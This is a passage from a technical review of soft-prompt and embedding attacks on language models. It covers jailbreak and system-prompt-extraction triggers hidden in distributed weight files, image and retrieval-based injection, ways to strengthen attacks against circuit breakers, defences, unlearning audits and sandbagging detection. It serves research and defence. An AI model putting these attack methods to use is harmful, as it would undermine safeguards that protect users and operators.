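| Attack | Vicuna-7B | Vicuna-13B | Mistral-7B | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOS | 96 | 95 | 82 | 60 |
| GCG | 51 | 48 | 30 | 21 |

With five vectors, SOS reached 88 on Llama 2. The GCG results may understate how well text prompts can work, because limited memory forced the researchers to test fewer swaps per step than usual. They counted a reply as a success if the model didn't refuse and gave a reasonable answer, but checked only some of the successes by hand.

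A jailbreak trigger helps only people who know it. It would be most useful against a company that downloaded the modified file and offered the model to the public, because the attacker could then jailbreak the model through an ordinary chat window. Yang and colleagues also trained triggers for other purposes. One made Mistral reveal its hidden system prompt word for word in 98 of 100 tests. Others inserted a false claim into the reply, and users could set off such a trigger unknowingly if it were a common word.

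People download models from third parties. Yang and colleagues found 248,317 downloads of one user's compressed version of Llama 2. Their experiments show that a modified file would work, but they didn't publish one or report finding one in circulation.

A dishonest distributor could also fine-tune hidden behaviour into the weights, but that usually takes ordinary training data as well, to keep the model's other abilities intact. SOS makes tampering easier because it needs only a few examples and leaves those abilities intact. But the change is confined to one row of a table, and anyone with the official file could look for it by comparing the two files. Compression makes the comparison harder because it changes the other rows slightly too.

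### Pictures and stored embeddings

Someone who supplies an image can't choose the resulting vectors freely, because the image encoder produces them. But pixel values can change in small steps, so gradients work much as they do for soft prompts. *Jailbreak Connectivity* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports average attack success rates of 84% on Qwen3-VL-8B, 86% on InternVL3.5-8B and 98% on Gemma-3-12B.

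They first trained two pictures that each jailbroke the model, then looked for others in between. Along a straight line between the two, 12 of 21 pictures worked. Kuratov and colleagues had found similar gaps between vectors that store text. Along a curve trained for the purpose, all 21 pictures worked. An attacker can therefore generate many more such pictures, so blocking known ones would do little good.

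Zhang and colleagues also attacked two closed models, GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Their success rates were 25 and 27 percentage points higher than those of FigStep, which writes the request inside a picture. This is consistent with the failures of Schwinn's and Schaeffer's kinds of attack on unfamiliar models, because Zhang and colleagues used feedback from the target. For each target, they trained one small classifier to predict whether the model would reply and another to predict whether the reply would be harmful, using pictures whose effect on that model they already knew. An attacker can collect this data through an ordinary interface, but has to send the target many pictures first, which gives the model's operator a chance to notice.

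The case for attacks through stored embeddings rests on an argument by Fort, who didn't test it on a retrieval system. Some retrieval systems pass documents to the language model as vectors, without turning them back into text. Fort argues that whoever controls such a system could insert any vectors they liked. The memory system *Memorilla* has this kind of design.

An attacker who controls a document can do much less than one who controls the stored vectors, because the system's own encoder produces the vectors from the document's text and the attacker can only choose the words. Many retrieval systems also use embeddings only to find documents and then give the model the text. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) attacks such systems with a two-part passage. The first part is written to make the system retrieve the passage, and the second contains the injected instruction. The attack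 works, but it uses only text, and the first part transfers less well to other embedding models.

### Where soft prompts add to the danger

Soft prompts add the most danger where the attacker can't change a model's weights but can influence its vectors, for example through pictures or stored embeddings. Transfer matters most in these cases because the attacker may not have access to the target's weights when training the prefix.

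A company that lightly fine-tunes an open vision-language model and keeps the result private may be the most exposed. An attacker could train pictures on the public version and send them to the private one. The results for related models suggest that some of these pictures would work. However, the soft prompt experiment covered only 800 steps of fine-tuning, and nobody has established how much more training would stop the transfer. A company that trained its own projector from scratch would be harder to attack with pictures trained on the public model, but an attacker could still use text prompts.

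## Tests of defences against embedding attacks

Ordinary refusal training uses only the embeddings of real tokens, so it doesn't prepare a model for other vectors. A developer can try to fix this by retraining the weights, or by adding protective vectors while the model runs. Most tests of these defences used text attacks. When researchers used embedding attacks, the results depended heavily on the strength of the attack.

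### Training on perturbed embeddings

Adversarial training puts attacks into a model's training data. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, did this with attacks on embeddings, a method known as continuous adversarial training. An inner loop takes a harmful request and trains a small change to each token's embedding, for ten steps, to make a harmful reply more probable. An outer loop then updates the model's weights so that it refuses despite the change. With *E* for the request's embeddings, δ for the changes, *h* for the harmful reply and *r* for the refusal "Sorry, I can't do that", the outer loop minimises

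−log p(r | E + δ) + log p(h | E + δ) − log p(u | x)

Here *x* is an ordinary request and *u* is a helpful reply to it. Without this last term, the model could satisfy the other two by refusing everything.

The inner loop can move each embedding by at most 5% to 10% of the average embedding's length. It takes little compute because it doesn't search through token swaps as GCG does. Each attack needs 20 passes through the model, compared with 2,570 for R2D2, an earlier method that trains against GCG suffixes. Over all of training, R2D2 used at least 299 times as many passes.

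This saving is useful only if the resulting model also refuses text attacks, which the training never includes. The distance from one token's embedding to another is usually much more than 10% of the embedding's length, and a suffix adds positions that the inner loop doesn't change. The method therefore relies on refusals generalising from small changes in a request's embeddings to different wording.

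### How well the protection carries over to text

Xhonneux and colleagues found that training on perturbed embeddings made text attacks less successful on average across five models with 2 to 7 billion weights. Fine-tuning one of the models in the same way but without the perturbations gave no protection. Across several versions of that model, the loss under embedding attack and the loss under the text attack GCG had a correlation of 0.99, but the reported p-value of 0.0075 implies that there were only four versions.

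Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, repeated the training on six models. The table shows attack success rates before and after training. The last column measures usefulness as the percentage of replies that a judge model preferred to an older OpenAI model's, adjusted for reply length.

| Model | GCG | PAIR | Replies preferred |
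|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 84.6 → 12.6 | 64.4 → 7.8 | 76.9 → 36.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 74.6 → 7.4 | 56.0 → 12.2 | 91.0 → 15.8 |
| Llama-2-7B | 41.0 → 23.6 | 24.2 → 13.4 | 86.7 → 67.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.2 → 3.4 | 41.8 → 5.0 | 86.0 → 45.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.2 → 20.6 | 46.2 → 15.2 | 91.1 → 77.1 |
| Gemma-2B | 41.8 → 18.0 | 21.0 → 4.4 | 64.0 → 41.8 |

Both attacks became less successful on every model, but the models also became less useful, and Mistral's usefulness collapsed. A model that answers ordinary questions this badly may also write harmful answers too poor for a judge to count, so some of the drop in attack success could come from general damage to the model.

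Fu and Wang also proved that the training can help against changes to the input itself. Their proof covers simplified transformers that predict a number from a series of worked examples. The upper bound on the error under attack falls as the inner loop's distance limit grows. But under their formula, for a fixed embedding matrix, the model's predictions also shrink towards zero as the limit grows, whatever the input. A model that ignores its input can't be misled by changes to it, but it isn't useful, so the theorem doesn't show that a model can become robust and stay useful.

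The protection can also depend on superficial features of the training requests. Xhonneux and colleagues noticed that their models, and the one trained with R2D2, tended to refuse commands but accept the same requests when they were worded politely. The R2D2 model refused "Tell me a story" but answered "Could you please tell me a story?", and harmful requests showed the same pattern.

*MixAT* (2025) used a stricter test, which counts a request as broken if any one of several text attacks succeeds. On this test, continuous adversarial training lowered the success rate on Zephyr-7B from 100% to about 70%, but on Llama-3-8B only from 90% to 82.5%. PAIR, an attack that rewrites the request, succeeded slightly more often against the trained Llama model than against the original. The paper's own training method rewrites each request persuasively, then perturbs the embeddings of the new text. It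 lowered the rate on Zephyr to 15%, which suggests that training on small changes around the original wording had covered too little of what text attackers can do.

A defence against one kind of text attack may not work against another. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) studied models that score text instead of writing it. Training them on perturbed embeddings or on GCG attacks did not reliably protect them against attacks that insert extra content into the text.

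### Circuit breakers under stronger attacks

Circuit breaking trains a model to change the direction of its internal vectors for harmful content while keeping its ordinary behaviour the same. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) tested it against an attack that could choose any input vectors. The attack succeeded 15.7% of the time on Mistral-7B-Instruct and 9.6% on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. These rates were surprisingly low because a year earlier, *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (2023) had questioned whether open models could be protected against embedding attacks at all, since robustness to attacks on continuous inputs had been an unsolved problem for a decade.

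Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, suspected that the attack was at fault and made three changes to it. They used the sign of the gradient instead of its size, because the original attack was very sensitive to the learning rate. They started from a short instruction instead of a row of the letter "x". They also generated 20 replies during training and counted the attack as successful if any of them was harmful.

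| Attack | Mistral | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 15.7 | 9.6 |
| New update rule and starting text | 57.2 | 51.7 |
| The same, with 20 replies | 100 | 100 |

Because of the row of "x", the original attack could get the model to produce the target opening and still get only more "x" after it. The test counted this failure as a success for the defence. Nearly half of the final 100% success rate comes from counting the best of 20 replies, but the first two changes alone more than tripled the rate on both models. Schwinn and Geisler also read some of the replies and found one mistake among 20 that the judge had marked as harmful and three among 20 that it had marked as safe.

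They suggest using unrestricted embedding attacks as a sanity check. If an attacker who can choose any vectors still fails, the attack probably needs improving before the failure can be credited to the defence.

### Training the model to interpret requests differently

*Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* describes a defence called LIRA, which trains a model to treat a disguised harmful request like the plain version it already refuses. The researchers first create a prefix that makes the model comply. They then train the model to respond to a request with this prefix as it originally responded to the request alone. They block the gradients that come directly from the reply, so that training mainly changes how the model represents the request. In an adversarial version, AdLIRA, the first third of the model's layers learns to produce internal vectors that get past the defence, and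 the middle third learns to counter them.

To test the defences, the researchers trained the embeddings of harmful requests, but they weakened this attack in two ways because it otherwise almost always succeeded. They could let it change only some of the numbers in each embedding, as few as 112 of 3,584 (3.125%) on Gemma 2 9B. They also ignored any number in the gradient smaller than a threshold, 0.000002 for that model. According to the paper's appendix, the threshold was the essential restriction.

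The success rates below are for attacks that could change every number in the embeddings, within the threshold. Gradient difference is a simpler defence that makes harmful replies less likely and harmless ones more likely.

| Defence | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original safety training | 86.9 | 95.3 | 93.8 |
| Gradient difference | 89.8 | 93.9 | 57.8 |
| Circuit breaking | 52.3 | 93.7 | 65.6 |
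| LIRA | 18.1 | 75.0 | 40.6 |
| AdLIRA | 9.6 | 49.2 | 28.1 |

AdLIRA did best on all three models. On the two larger models, it caused no refusals of harmless requests and hardly affected general knowledge. On Gemma 2 2B, it lowered accuracy on a general knowledge test by 5.9 percentage points.

The same paper tested PEZ, the rounding attack that had failed to produce exact harmful strings for Zou and colleagues. This time PEZ had 60 tokens, 5,000 steps and ten attempts per request, and it only had to make the model comply. It succeeded on 57.1% of requests against Gemma 2 9B with its original safety training. Circuit breaking reduced this to 22.2%, and AdLIRA reduced it to 1.5%. Circuit breaking had almost no effect on the embedding attack, so a defence can weaken a particular text search while leaving the model open to vectors. The researchers did not test attacks that paraphrase the request,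 which continuous adversarial training had often failed to stop in *MixAT*, so many working text prompts may remain despite AdLIRA's 1.5% result.

### What a limit on the attacker measures

Someone who has downloaded a model faces none of these limits, so the 49.2% for AdLIRA is not an estimate of how often such a person would fail. The unrestricted attack almost always succeeded, which means that working vectors still existed for nearly every request. The defence only made them harder for a weakened attack to find.

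Limiting the number of dimensions reduces how much information the attacker can put into each position, but 112 numbers per embedding still leave 2,240 numbers to adjust in a 20-token request. The models that Fort tested needed about 15 to 48 numbers to control one output token. At similar rates, 2,240 numbers would control at least 46 tokens, and the attack's target had only 16. The results agree with this estimate. Even with 112 numbers per embedding, the attack succeeded more often against the other defences than it did against AdLIRA with all 3,584.

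The threshold is harder to interpret because the paper describes it as a minimum step size and compares it with the distance between tokens, but applies it to gradients, which measure how quickly the loss changes rather than how far a vector moves. Multiplying the loss by ten would make every gradient ten times larger and let more of them past the threshold, without changing the model or the available vectors. A defence that merely flattened the loss around harmful requests would therefore score better, which may partly explain the ranking of the defences. One way to check would be to set each model's threshold at a fixed fraction of its typical gradient.

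The researchers found it useless to limit the distance from the original embeddings, though this seems a more natural limit. Successful unrestricted attacks left the embeddings' lengths and directions almost unchanged, so there was little room to weaken the attack by reducing the distance. In 3,584 dimensions, a small change along the gradient affects the loss about 60 times (√3,584) as much as a typical random change of the same length. This helps explain why random noise had to be longer than the embeddings to break Llama-3.1-8B's refusals, while trained changes could be small.

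Cosine similarity can also make a change look smaller than it is. If two vectors have the same length and a similarity of 0.98, the distance between them is 20% of that length. The inner loop of Xhonneux and colleagues could move an embedding at most half that far, so their training would not have covered such a change. A soft prompt is even further from that training, because its vectors can move any distance and occupy new positions.

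Tests that limit the number of attack steps measure how much computation an attack needs. At the speed Schwinn and colleagues reported, the 2,000 steps they used against circuit breaking would take less than 15 seconds per request, so the defence slowed the attack, but the attack still needed little computation.

### Trained vectors as protection

A company that hosts a model can defend it by adding trained vectors of its own, without changing the weights. This can't protect a model that people download, because anyone running it can leave the vectors out. Tests of such defences have therefore mostly used attackers who can only enter text.

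In *Dynamic Deep Prompt Optimization for Defending Against Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs*, Obidov, Yu and colleagues (2026) generate a new protective vector for each request. A small network partway through the model takes the internal vector at the request's last token and produces this vector, which the remaining layers process with the rest. The researchers trained the network on 50 jailbreak examples and a set of harmless requests, so that the model would refuse the former and answer the latter helpfully. They tested it with plain harmful requests and eight kinds of text jailbreak. The table gives average success rates.

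| Model | No defence | One fixed vector | A new vector per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 6.8 | 12.3 | 0.8 |
| DeepSeek | 59.5 | 22.9 | 0.4 |
| Vicuna | 35.4 | 47.2 | 0.7 |
| Llama 2 | 9.6 | 9.5 | 1.4 |
| OpenChat | 71.2 | 79.3 | 1.0 |

A single fixed vector at the same layer made three of the five models easier to attack. Generating five or ten vectors per request was no more reliable than generating one, so the benefit came from adapting the vectors to the request rather than from more trained numbers.

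Some of the attacks were weak even without the defence. GCG succeeded only 7.3% of the time on the undefended Llama 3 model, compared with 47.5% on Llama-3-8B in *MixAT*. Weak attacks don't explain the results on OpenChat, where most attacks worked well without the defence. More seriously, the researchers assumed an attacker who knows the model's weights, but reported no attacks that used embeddings or were designed to get around the defence. The small network is differentiable, so an attacker with a copy could run GCG through the whole system to look for text that also makes the network produce a harmless-looking vector.

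Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*, used a soft prompt to keep an application's hidden instructions secret. Over 80% of the 1,200 commercial applications they tested revealed these instructions to users who asked in the right way, and about half of the applications that leaked had an explicit rule against it. In open models, the researchers found that successful attacks shifted attention from such a rule to the user's message. Their defence, AREA, places trained vectors directly after the rule. Training increases attention to the rule when the model begins its reply, teaches a fixed refusal and penalises changes to ordinary replies.

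A judge model scored leaks from 1 to 10. On three open models, a written rule alone gave average scores between 4.7 and 6.1, while adding the soft prompt lowered them to between 1.4 and 2.1. The usefulness of ordinary replies fell by less than one point out of ten.

Unlike Obidov and colleagues, these researchers also tested attackers who knew about the defence. The attacks imitated the protective rule, buried the request under long harmless text, asked for the instructions in code or tried to avoid the refusal. Average leak scores stayed below 1.4. The researchers then had a language model revise its attacks over many rounds. Leaks increased slightly when the model had access only to the application's replies. In a harsher test, the researchers picked the best attacks by comparing the replies with the real instructions, which an outsider couldn't do. After 90 rounds, the replies' similarity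 to the hidden text reached about 0.67, roughly the same as with the written rule alone under ordinary attacks. Most of these leaks were paraphrases, but a paraphrase may be enough to copy an application.

None of these attackers could feed in vectors, which is realistic for a commercial application. The researchers also tried AREA in three working assistants whose software accepted only text, so they had to convert the trained vectors into tokens. Leaks still fell substantially compared with no defence. This result is unexpected because rounding had usually ruined soft prompts trained as jailbreaks, but the written rule was also present and may have prevented some of the leaks. Testing the assistants with the rule alone would show how much the converted tokens added.

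## What a successful soft prompt reveals about a model

When a soft prompt makes a model state a fact, the fact may already have been in the model's weights, or training may have put it into the prompt's vectors. The reply can be exactly the same in both cases. Which one is true matters most when an auditor wants to know whether a model still has information that unlearning was meant to remove.

### Targets that leave out the answer

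In the Harry Potter test, Schwinn and colleagues raised the unlearned model's accuracy from 3.6% to as much as 30.9%, compared with 34.5% for the original Llama 2. The training targets did not contain the answers. One reply under attack began "Indeed, the village is named" and continued with Hogsmeade, a name the vectors could not have learned from the target, so it must have come from the weights.

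The attack's 30.9% can't be compared directly with the original model's 34.5%, because the original model had only one attempt at each question. The attack had up to 3,200, since the researchers decoded answers from all 32 layers at each of 100 training steps. Without a soft prompt, the unlearned model answered 27.8% of the questions correctly at least once in 100 sampled replies. That is slightly more than the 25.5% the best soft prompt reached in 100 steps when only the model's ordinary output counted. Sampling had a small advantage in this comparison, because the researchers tried five randomness settings and reported the best.

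Sampling and soft prompts together reached 38.2%. The original model would probably also have improved with more attempts, so this doesn't mean the unlearned model knew more than the original did.

Soft prompts made correct answers more frequent. At steps where the vectors produced the agreeable opening, 9.7% of replies were correct, compared with 3.6% of replies sampled with ordinary text prompts. The researchers supplied the opening when they generated the replies, so it may account for some of the gain. Either way, the answers came from the model's weights, and text prompts alone also produced many of them.

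The same team's results on TOFU, the test with invented authors, are harder to interpret. The target, "Sure, the answer is", contained no information about the correct answer, but a reply can overlap with that answer just by repeating words from the question. Each score is also presumably the highest overlap among 100 replies, though the paper says the lowest. Running the attack on a model not trained on the invented authors would have shown how much overlap to expect by chance.

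### Targets that contain the answer

Haokun Chen and three co-authors ran that comparison in *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models*, but they trained the vectors to reproduce the whole correct answer. They placed the vectors after the question and trained them for up to 3,000 steps. If training failed, they doubled the number of vectors, up to 16.

The soft prompt attacks targeted nine versions each of Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. One was the released model, which had not been trained on the invented authors. Another had been fine-tuned on them, and the other seven had been fine-tuned and then put through different unlearning methods. The table gives the average number of vectors needed per answer.

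| Version | Llama 2 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Never trained on the facts | 3.07 | 3.11 |
| Trained on the facts | 2.95 | 3.21 |
| Trained, then unlearned (seven methods) | 3.06 to 3.40 | 3.11 to 3.33 |

About three vectors were enough to produce the facts from the unlearned models and also from models that couldn't have contained them. An auditor who attacked only the unlearned models might therefore conclude, without good evidence, that they still contained the facts.

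None of the differences between versions was statistically significant (the smallest p-value was 0.509), but some versions may still have been easier to attack than others. The number of vectors varied widely between questions, and the reported figures imply only about 47 measurements per model, so the test would reliably detect only differences of about two vectors or more. The results do show that a successful attack of this kind is no evidence that a model has the relevant knowledge, because the attack also succeeds on models that lack it.

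More training steps can also make up for having fewer vectors. With 10,000 steps instead of 3,000, one or two vectors were enough for every answer. This is a problem for any measure that treats the number of vectors as a property of the model, including Nordby's conditional distance, because with enough training that number can barely differ between versions.

The researchers also looked for a difference in the trained vectors themselves. They trained a classifier to distinguish vectors made for the released model from vectors made for the fine-tuned one. It separated its training examples but could not reliably classify vectors made for the unlearned models.

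In the Harry Potter test, the unlearned model needed an average of 4.1 to 6.5 vectors, depending on how the prompt was formatted. Llama 3, which had not unlearned anything, needed 5.6. Llama 3 had probably seen plenty of text about Harry Potter, so the test probably didn't include a model that had never learned the material. Three difficult questions also affected the averages heavily. Leaving them out lowered one average from 4.12 vectors to 1.61.

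When the researchers used the chat format and paraphrased the questions by hand, the unlearned model revealed all the information, so text prompts were enough without any automated search. *REBEL* (2026) found that optimised text prompts could often recover knowledge that several widely used unlearning methods had supposedly removed.

### Random strings

*Soft Token Attacks* also used targets that no model could have memorised. Each was a random string drawn from the 94 visible characters on a standard keyboard. The input contained only the soft prompt, with no question. One vector could make the model output a string of 150 characters, and ten could make it output more than 400. The paper gives these lengths in tokens in one place, but its method and graph show that they were measured in characters.

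A random character carries log₂ 94 = 6.55 bits, so 150 of them carry about 980 bits, all of which must come from the vector. This is well below the roughly 4,500 bits that Kuratov and colleagues stored in one vector for Llama-3.1-8B. Fort had also forced random text. The 400 characters aren't a limit either, because the researchers stopped at ten vectors for lack of computing power. Some strings took several restarts, but none took more than ten.

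Forcing a model to reproduce a passage with a soft prompt does not show whether the model had memorised it. *Memory Tokens* (2025) trained a single embedding to make a frozen model reproduce a given text word for word. Kuratov and colleagues found that books from a model's training data were no easier to store in a soft prompt than newer fan fiction.

A universal soft prompt trained on full answers could also memorise them. If each answer is one of 100 possible years, it takes about 6.6 bits to specify, so 980 bits could in principle hold about 148 answers. Training one prompt on many questions therefore doesn't rule out memorisation, and the auditor still needs to test it on new questions.

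### When an answer must have come from the weights

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give a precise definition of removed information. One of their examples is whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. Suppose the true answer had been 1949, and the model had learned that instead. If unlearning really removes the answer, the final weights should not differ in any predictable way between the two cases. With *Y* for the answer, θ for the weights before unlearning and *U* for the unlearning procedure, the condition is

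I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. The definition is meant for facts that nobody could work out from general knowledge.

A soft prompt audit needs a question and training material that reveal nothing about *Y*. The reply depends on the question, the weights and the trained vectors, and the vectors depend on the weights and the training material, so a reply that predicts *Y* better than guessing must then get that information from the weights. Schwinn and colleagues' Harry Potter targets nearly meet this condition. The training material in *Soft Token Attacks* fails it because it contains *Y* itself.

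Deeb and Roger's own test uses fine-tuning. They split the unlearned facts at random, retrain the model on 628 of them and test it on another 157. Retraining can undo whatever stops the model from answering, but it shouldn't teach the 157 facts, because the others don't imply them. The researchers measure

recovery rate = accuracy of the retrained unlearned model / accuracy of the retrained original model

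Both accuracies are for the held-out facts. For information learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% for every tested unlearning method that did little damage to the models' other abilities. These methods had therefore hidden most of the information rather than removing it. An auditor could likewise train a universal soft prompt on some of the facts and test it on the rest.

### Why new questions are not enough

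Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, trained soft prompts to get facts out of BERT, an early language model that fills in missing words. On facts that were not in the training set, the soft prompts reached 48.6% accuracy, compared with 42.2% for text prompts found by automated search. This gain may not mean that BERT knew more than the text prompts had shown, because facts about different people or places are often less independent than they look.

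A simple word-counting classifier, fitted only to the facts used to train the prompts, got 24.6% of the test facts right with no other knowledge of the world. It could learn, for example, that organisations with "football" in their names usually belong to FIFA. Trained prompts also produced some correct answers when researchers replaced BERT's embeddings with random numbers, because training on other facts had taught the prompts patterns that helped with new ones.

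Targets without answers avoid this problem, but the format of the test can cause a similar one. *Deep Ignorance* trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove text about certain hazardous areas of biology. The filtered models make good controls because they never learned the subject. The researchers then trained universal changes to the vectors in several layers, including the first, to make the models answer biology questions correctly, and tested these changes on other questions.

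The attack noticeably raised the filtered models' scores on multiple-choice questions, but not when the models had to rate each possible answer separately, without seeing the alternatives. The researchers suspect that the attack had taught the models general tricks for multiple-choice tests. One such trick, always choosing the longest answer, scores 46% on the original version of this test, compared with 25% for guessing. The scores rose even though the researchers had already removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone.

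### An audit with and without a control

In a hypothetical example, a developer says that a model has unlearned the birthplaces of 200 minor composers, all from one small country. An auditor trains a universal soft prompt on questions about 100 of them, with the target "Sure, this composer was born in", and then asks about the other 100. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for this model and for a control model with the same design and training, except that the control's data left out the composers.

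| Model | No attack | Soft prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 80 | 85 |
| Unlearned | 5 | 34 |
| Control | 4 | 31 |

The soft prompt raises the unlearned model's score from 5% to 34%, but the control's score in the last row rises almost as much, so the increase is weak evidence that the unlearned model retained the birthplaces. Before the attack, both models mostly output some version of "I don't know." With the soft prompt, they guess the capital, which is correct for about three in ten of the composers. Without the control, the audit would look convincing because the targets contain no birthplaces and the test questions are new.

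If *u*, *c* and *o* are the attacked scores of the unlearned, control and original models, a rough estimate of how much knowledge the unlearned model has kept is

(u − c) / (o − c) = (34 − 31) / (85 − 31) = 6%

The scores of the unlearned model and the control differ by only three questions, which could easily be chance. If the control had scored 6% instead of 31%, the estimate would have been 35%, and the auditor would have had good evidence that the unlearned model had kept some of the facts. If the auditor had trained a separate soft prompt on each correct birthplace, all three models would probably have scored close to 100%.

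If the facts are invented, any model trained before their invention is a suitable control. A control for facts that a model learned in pretraining requires training a second model without them, which is expensive. The filtered models from *Deep Ignorance* are public, but they can serve as controls only for the subject that their training data left out.

If the attack fails, the information may be gone or the search may have been poor, so the auditor needs a different kind of control. Research on sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability, uses "password-locked" models, which are trained to answer well only when the prompt contains a password. Researchers therefore know that the ability is there. If a soft prompt attack can't bring it out without the password, the attack's failure on an unlearned model is weak evidence that the information is gone.

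### Soft prompts compared with fine-tuning

Nordby prefers soft prompts to fine-tuning for measuring what a model can do, because changing the weights might add abilities the original model lacked. The random strings show that soft prompts can add information too. But soft prompts leave the weights unchanged, so they are a reasonable way to measure what someone could get from the model by changing only its input.

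Nordby also used soft prompts to look for sandbagging in three Pythia models, which had been trained to predict a large collection of text called the Pile. If a soft prompt made a model much better at this, the model might have been holding back. Prompts of 1 to 64 vectors did not improve any of the three models. The largest model did slightly worse with prompts of every length, which suggests that the prompts were imperfectly trained, so the test could have missed a small hidden ability.

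Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, used 65 versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained to unlearn hazardous biology to compare embedding attacks with fine-tuning. They made every attack universal to avoid forcing answers the way Fort had. The table gives scores on four-choice questions for some of the unlearning methods. The text column shows the best of five text attacks, and the tampering column shows the best of six attacks on the model's embeddings, internal vectors or weights.

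| Model | No attack | Text | Tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70 | 75 | 71 |
| RMU | 26 | 34 | 57 |
| ELM | 24 | 38 | 71 |
| Circuit breaking | 26 | 28 | 66 |
| TAR | 28 | 29 | 36 |

The text attacks' scores on the unlearned models are all below the 46% that a model could reach by always choosing the longest answer, so they aren't strong evidence of recovered knowledge. Most of the tampering scores are well above 46%. TAR resisted best, but it had also damaged the model's fluency.

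Fine-tuning was especially effective. For six of the eight unlearning methods, a single training step on 64 examples raised the score by more than 25 percentage points. One step is unlikely to teach a model that much biology, so the model must already have had most of the knowledge. Fine-tuning for thousands of steps on the relevant papers would be weaker evidence of this, because the model could learn the subject from them.

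The speed of recovery isn't a perfect guide either, since some models are harder to teach. *DETER* (2026) found that suppressing a subject during pretraining made the subject harder to teach later than filtering it out of the data did. A model may therefore learn slowly because it was trained to resist learning, rather than because it knew little.

Across the 65 models, the success of embedding attacks was correlated with that of the best text attack, so models that were weak against one tended to be weak against the other. This suggests that the two kinds of attack exploit some of the same weaknesses. However, many of the models were successive versions from the same training run, so they are not 65 independent cases. For a separate set of private text attacks by the UK AI Security Institute, Che and colleagues name only pruning, which deletes some of the weights, and fine-tuning on harmless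 text as still clearly correlated, not embedding attacks.

Fine-tuning gave a more cautious estimate of the danger. The better of two fine-tuning methods did at least as well as the best of the five text attacks on 64 of the 65 models, and at least as well as the private attacks on 60.

Later studies also treat fine-tuning as the standard. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) calls it the most widely adopted way to bring out hidden abilities. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) uses it as the benchmark for a method that alters a model's internal vectors. On one password-locked version of Mistral-7B, that method recovered 99% of the gap between performance with and without the password. Changing the vectors in a random direction recovered almost nothing, which shows that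 disturbing them wasn't enough by itself.

### What compliance shows

When a soft prompt jailbreaks a chat model into complying with a harmful request, the attack may have dictated the text, removed a refusal or brought out a hidden ability.

If the training target already contains the text an attack is meant to elicit, the soft prompt dictates that text to the model. Training toward a short agreeable opening avoids this. With a longer target, the judge should score only what comes after it. A text prompt can also supply the answer. In *Deep Ignorance*, models trained on filtered data could answer questions about hazardous biology when the prompt included a passage with the answer. An attacker who already has the information can put it into a prompt, as words or as vectors, and get it back, but gains little from doing so.

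Most jailbreaks are best explained as removing the model's refusals, since the base version of Llama 2 already complied with most harmful requests. Compliance doesn't show that the model's answers are correct.

An attack can even reduce a model's ability while increasing its compliance. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, ran nine attacks on 21 open models and scored the replies from 0 to 1 for compliance, detail and persuasiveness. When they chose the full fine-tuning settings that maximised this score, Qwen3-8B became more compliant, but its accuracy on a general knowledge and reasoning test fell from 59% to 18%. In their main results, they therefore allowed only attacks that reduced the test score by no more than a tenth.

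Under that rule, the three strongest fine-tuning attacks had average scores of 0.81 to 0.84, while the embedding attack had a comparatively mild effect on models with 7 to 8 billion weights. Schwinn and colleagues, by contrast, reported 100% success rates on models of that size, but they counted an attack as successful if it worked at any of 20 steps. A soft prompt can therefore be very good at getting past a refusal but a poor way to find out how much harm a model could do.

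To show that a model has a hidden ability, an evaluation would need questions with known answers. The model would have to do badly on them without simply refusing, then do well under a soft prompt trained on other questions. A control model without the relevant training would have to score near chance. For hazardous subjects, the control could also show whether the judge rewards confident writing instead of knowledge, which would be the case if it rated the control's replies as just as dangerous as the tested model's.
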